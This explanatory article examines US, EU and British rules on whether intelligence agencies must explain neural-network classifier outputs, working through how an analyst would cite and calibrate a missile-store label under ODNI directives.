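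Under the directive, analysts should describe the quality of their "sources, data, and methodologies" and explain the uncertainty in their major judgments. They should also separate information from assumptions and judgments, consider alternative explanations, and tell readers when a judgment has changed. A classifier is a methodology in the ordinary sense of the word, although the directive does not mention AI.

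Each agency must review its own products against these standards. ODNI also reviews products on selected subjects or regions and reports its findings to Congress. An analyst who thinks a product breaks the standards can complain within her agency and then to ODNI's ombuds, an independent official. The directive sets no penalties, and reviewers can catch a badly sourced label only in the products they examine.

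According to ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards*, the director reapproved the standards in June 2023. ODNI still listed Directive 203 in July 2026, and the White House has not revoked it.

### The 2020 principles and framework

ODNI published two documents on AI ethics in July 2020. One, *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, is a short list of general norms. In it, ODNI promises the public and the agencies' customers "appropriate transparency" about AI, as far as security allows.

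ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) is more specific, and is the most direct US rule on the subject. It calls for agencies to use "explainable and understandable methods, to the extent practicable", so that users and overseers understand how and why the AI produced its output. It also warns that AI can get the expected result "despite using inappropriate criteria", such as spurious cues.

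The words "to the extent practicable" leave a large loophole, because the developer of a deep network could argue that no faithful explanation is practicable. The experiments with planted cues would partly support that argument. ODNI also calls the framework a guide and not a checklist. It consists mostly of questions, and a team could answer them all honestly without being able to explain its network's decisions. The questions include how much explainability a given purpose requires, how an agency will get it from an outside supplier, and what an analyst would tell a reader who asks "How do you know this?"

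Enforcement of the intelligence community's AI ethics framework depends on documentation. Ben Huebner, who headed ODNI's civil liberties office, pointed to the records that the framework asks developers to keep, which lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could then read, according to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020).

Congress has since given the two documents some legal weight through its intelligence authorization acts. Under section 3334m of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the director's AI policies must be consistent with the 2020 principles and framework "or any successor guidance". A director can therefore replace the documents but not ignore them. Officials must also set standards, in proportion to risk, for testing models on qualities that include transparency. These standards must cover object recognition, the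 task of Project Maven's models. But the law does not define transparency, and an agency could take it to mean good documentation rather than reasons for each output.

The next intelligence authorization act seems unlikely to settle whether agencies must explain a model's output. JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act* reports that the Senate committee's 2027 bill would expand oversight of the agencies' AI. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* reports that the House committee's bill would fund wider access to the most advanced models. Neither article mentions a duty to explain a model's output.

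### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework bound military and intelligence agencies that used AI in national security systems. Its risk rules dealt more with testing and supervision than with explaining individual outputs, but two of them would have mattered to anyone citing a classifier's output.

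One rule banned agencies from distributing analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without a warning that made this clear to readers. The other presumed a use of AI to be "high-impact" if it significantly influenced certain decisions, such as classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist where that could affect the person's safety or liberty. A system like SKYNET would have met this description if officials had used its scores for such decisions.

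Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to test it in a realistic setting, train operators in how it was likely to fail, and guard against overreliance. Where feasible, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

President Trump ended these rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This guidance must include the framework issued with NSM-25. ODNI's *AI Ethics* page still listed the framework in July 2026, so a listing on such a page is weak evidence that a document is in force. The 2020 principles are probably unaffected, because they are four years older than NSM-25 and have a separate legal basis.

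The new memorandum binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It still holds agency heads accountable for lawful use, and still requires agencies to test their systems and staff to learn about AI's limitations. Systems must also be reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An agency could do this by counting a network's errors and withdrawing it if there were too many, without knowing why it chose any label.

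The memorandum does not mention explanation. It also drops the ban on analysis produced only by AI and not marked as such, the list of high-impact uses, and the detailed steps required before use. Some of these could return, because Trump ordered a new governance policy by 3 September 2026. It must be consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies, which require testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI. Standard testing methods were due by 3 October. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so outsiders may not be able to read all the rules.

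Enforcement depends mainly on agency heads and contracts. Unless they grant a temporary exception, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policy.

ODNI's own directive on AI is in a more awkward position. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, dates from January 2025, three days before Trump took office, and ODNI later made technical amendments to it. It has three provisions that bear on explanation:

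- Agencies must tell recipients when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.
- Staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's findings when appropriate.
- Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can meet Directive 203.

The last provision comes closest to setting a requirement for the system itself, because an analyst cannot describe the quality of her method if the network's developer has given her no error rates. Each agency has a chief AI officer to oversee compliance and must audit its AI periodically.

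It is unclear how much of Directive 505 still applies. ODNI based it partly on laws that a presidential memorandum cannot repeal, but the directive also requires agencies to follow the risk rules in NSM-25 and the 2024 framework, which Trump has revoked. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still included it in July 2026, on an archived site that ODNI no longer updates. The provisions above probably stand until ODNI revises them. If they do not, the notices that the NGA puts on its machine-generated products may be largely voluntary.

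### A network's label in a finished assessment

Suppose that a network labels a building in a satellite image "missile store", with a class score of 0.93, and an analyst wants to use the label in an assessment. Directive 203 gives her two sets of words for expressing probability:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
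| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

A class score is not the probability that the label is right, so it would be a mistake to look up 0.93 in the table and write that the building is "very likely" a missile store.

To estimate that probability, she needs test results and a base rate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 similar buildings in the region are missile stores, and the network finds 90 percent of them but wrongly marks 5 percent of the others. It will then mark 45 real stores and about 47 other buildings, so the label is right 49 percent of the time and the correct term is "roughly even chance". If the false-alarm rate, which her screen does not show, were 10 percent, the label would be right 32 percent of the time and the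 correct term would be "unlikely".

Other evidence, such as an intercepted radio call, could raise the probability. If that kind of call is four times as common near real missile stores as near other buildings, and the call and the label are independent, the probability would rise from 49 to 79 percent, or "likely".

The analyst also has to be careful with the word "confidence". Engineers often use it for a model's class score, but in an assessment it means how well she thinks the evidence supports her judgment. Directive 203 says she may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. If she wrote that the network had identified the site "with 93 percent confidence", readers might confuse the network's score with her own confidence in the judgment.

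The rules on citation are in ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which was still listed in July 2026. It applies to types of product that agencies designate, chiefly those based on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. For each source, an endnote has to give the originator, the date and an identifier that lets the reader find it. The analyst also describes anything that affects the source's quality, such as its accuracy, its age or possible deception.

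Analysts should cite the most original suitable source. When a network has labelled an image, they should cite the image as well as the label. If a source can change or disappear, the agency has to keep a record for at least a year. A useful record would include the image, the network's output and the model version.

Her description of the source might read: "A classifier labelled the building a missile store. In tests on similar images, it found 90 percent of missile stores but also gave that label to 5 percent of other buildings. Nobody has tested it on decoys." She would then state separately whether she thinks the building is a missile store, since that is a conclusion drawn from information such as the classifier's label. She should also say what else the building could be, perhaps a fertiliser warehouse.

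If a later version of the network changes the label, Directive 203 requires her to explain any resulting change in her judgment. Without that explanation, a reader who saw the probability fall from 79 to 40 percent might assume that something had happened at the site, when only the software had changed.

A heat map would satisfy almost none of these requirements. It does not give an error rate, a base rate or the age of the training data. It could help her explain why she believes the label if it highlighted a blast wall she could identify herself, but the wall would then be the evidence. The map might also highlight the wall even if the network had ignored it, as with the hospital tags.

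Including the map would create more work, because Directive 203 holds the analytic content of pictures to the same standards as text. She would have to name the method, report how well it did in faithfulness tests, and warn readers what it cannot show. Very polished visuals can also convey more certainty than the intelligence supports, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. A photograph with the blast wall marked and a note that an analyst identified it would usually serve the reader better. She could cite a reason written by a language model as something the model produced, but, as with the map, not as the known cause of the label.

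The article also argues that the standards need to be updated for AI. It calls for analysts to record the data that went into a model, the prompts they used and why they chose that model. This would be a modest change, since Directive 203, read carefully, already covers much of it, but explicit rules would be harder to overlook than a general reference to methodologies.

### Speed first or reasons first

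The 2026 memorandum reflects a wider disagreement about when an agency knows enough about an AI system to use it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

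ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020) records that John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, approved the ethics principles and said that agencies could not lead in technology "without recognizing and acting on its ethical implications". In 2026, as CIA director, he said "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive". The two statements are compatible, but the emphasis has clearly shifted from ethics to speed.

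The argument for deploying classifiers quickly is that delay also causes errors. If analysts without a classifier miss half of the missile stores in a region, withholding a good but unexplained one for a year means another year of missing that many. Rivals may not wait, and an agency can learn things from a limited trial that it would never learn from a review on paper. Experiments give this argument some support. They have found that explanations add little to people's accuracy on average, so an agency that delayed every classifier until it had a heat map might gain almost nothing.

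Those who want explanations before AI is used worry most about people who cannot correct a mistake. At the launch of the 2020 documents, Huebner stressed that the agencies needed AI that was explainable, secure and ethical, FedScoop reported. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the advocacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The White House answers that civil liberties are "non-negotiable", as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. The memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties, but it no longer specifies what an agency must check before labeling someone a threat.

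The argument for releasing a model early and learning from its use depends largely on how quickly the agency would discover a wrong label. If a model mistakes a bus for a tank and a drone films the same road an hour later, an early release may do little harm and yield useful data. The argument is weak when a model wrongly labels a traveller a courier, because he may never learn of it and the extra surveillance may turn up ambiguous facts that seem to confirm the label. The 2024 framework's list of high-impact uses made roughly this distinction, which is a good reason to restore a similar list even if the framework's other procedures were too slow.

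A demand for "reasons" can mean a demand for information about the model or for a faithful account of every decision. Error rates by region and season, a test for suspected spurious cues and a record of the model's version would help an analyst follow Directive 203, and agencies can produce them without solving the problem of explaining a deep network. Requiring a faithful account of every decision would rule out most of the classifiers that agencies now use for images.

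### The European Union and Britain

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that seriously affects them, if the organisation based it on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation has to cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It does not have to describe what happened inside the network, so an employer might comply by saying that a model ranked an applicant low and that a manager relied on the ranking.

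Intelligence agencies are largely outside the EU AI Act. Article 2 excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor operates them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so any duty to explain such a system has to come from national law or human rights law. The act can still apply if police use an intelligence agency's face-recognition network to investigate ordinary crime. The exclusion is already in effect, but the EU is still phasing in the rules for high-risk systems that the right to an explanation depends on.

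Britain has left the EU and regulates its intelligence agencies mainly through the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which Parliament amended in 2024. To intercept communications in bulk, an agency needs a warrant from a minister and the approval of a judicial commissioner, usually a senior judge. Staff may select material for examination only for approved purposes and when doing so is necessary and proportionate. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office inspects the agencies, with advice from a panel of technical experts, and people can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

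These rules control access to data more closely than they control the models that analyse it. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody had to authorise in advance the use of search terms linked to particular people. A trained network has no list of search terms for a supervisor to read, so to judge whether its selections were proportionate, an inspector would have to test it on sample data and see whom it picked out.

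British law comes close to requiring an explanation. Under section 98 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a person can ask an intelligence service for "knowledge of the reasoning underlying the processing" of their data if the service has applied the results to them. But section 110 allows the service to refuse where national security requires it, and this exemption is likely to apply to someone whom a classifier has flagged as a possible spy.

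*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, examines how to convey AI's uncertainty to senior officials. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the country's top-level assessments, and the signals agency GCHQ commissioned the work. The report recommends standard wording for AI's limitations and guidance on when an assessment should mention AI. It also recommends keeping the main text readable for non-specialists, with technical details available to those who want them. It proposes formal accreditation for AI systems and optional expert briefings before high-stakes decisions that depend heavily on AI.

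These recommendations are not binding, but they suit the missile-store case well. The minister would read that there is a "realistic possibility" (the British term for roughly 40 to 50 percent) that the building is a missile store. Her adviser could look up the false-alarm rate, and a specialist could examine the tests. A heat map might be useful in the specialist's layer, because the specialist would know how to question it.

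### How secrecy limits explanations

An explanation can help the person it describes evade detection. If an agency told a suspected courier that a model had flagged his phone because he kept swapping handsets, he could stop swapping them. Error rates are usually less sensitive, but if an agency published that its tank classifier works poorly in snow, an army would know to move its tanks when it snows. Agencies therefore have a good reason to withhold some explanations, and they can easily use that reason to hide a bad classifier.

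When an agency publishes an assessment, Directive 206 requires it to remove the sourcing information, so the public could read that a site stores missiles, for example, without learning that the judgment relied on a neural network. Under Directive 505, an agency can omit the notice that AI influenced its data if including it would reveal sources or methods. Both Biden's framework and Trump's memorandum state that they create no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

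Overseers with security clearances, such as inspectors general, privacy officers and congressional committees, can see much more and can ask for test results and records. But if the agency itself has only a class score and an unreliable heat map, its files will contain no better explanation. A supplier may also treat its methods as trade secrets, a problem the 2020 framework covers in its questions about third-party AI.

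Anyone who challenges a decision in court must also first show that it affected them. Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist who appeared in the SKYNET slides, sued the US government in 2017, claiming that it had put him on a kill list. A federal judge dismissed his claims in 2018 because only speculation connected the slides to such a list. She let a second journalist's case continue, but dismissed it in 2019 after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Neither man learned whether a list existed or why a model might have put someone on it.

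Britain's tribunal can examine secret evidence itself, which avoids part of this problem. But if it does not rule in a complainant's favour, it tells him only that it has not done so, so he cannot tell whether the agency never looked at him or watched him lawfully because of a classifier's score.

Agencies can sometimes disclose part of their reasoning. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon found that the procedure for challenging a place on the US No Fly List, which bars people from boarding aircraft, was unconstitutional. The government then began to tell US citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list and, where it could, to give them an unclassified summary of the reasons. A summary of a neural network's decision would be useful if it named facts the person could dispute, such as a trip he never took, but the model's score alone would give him nothing to dispute.
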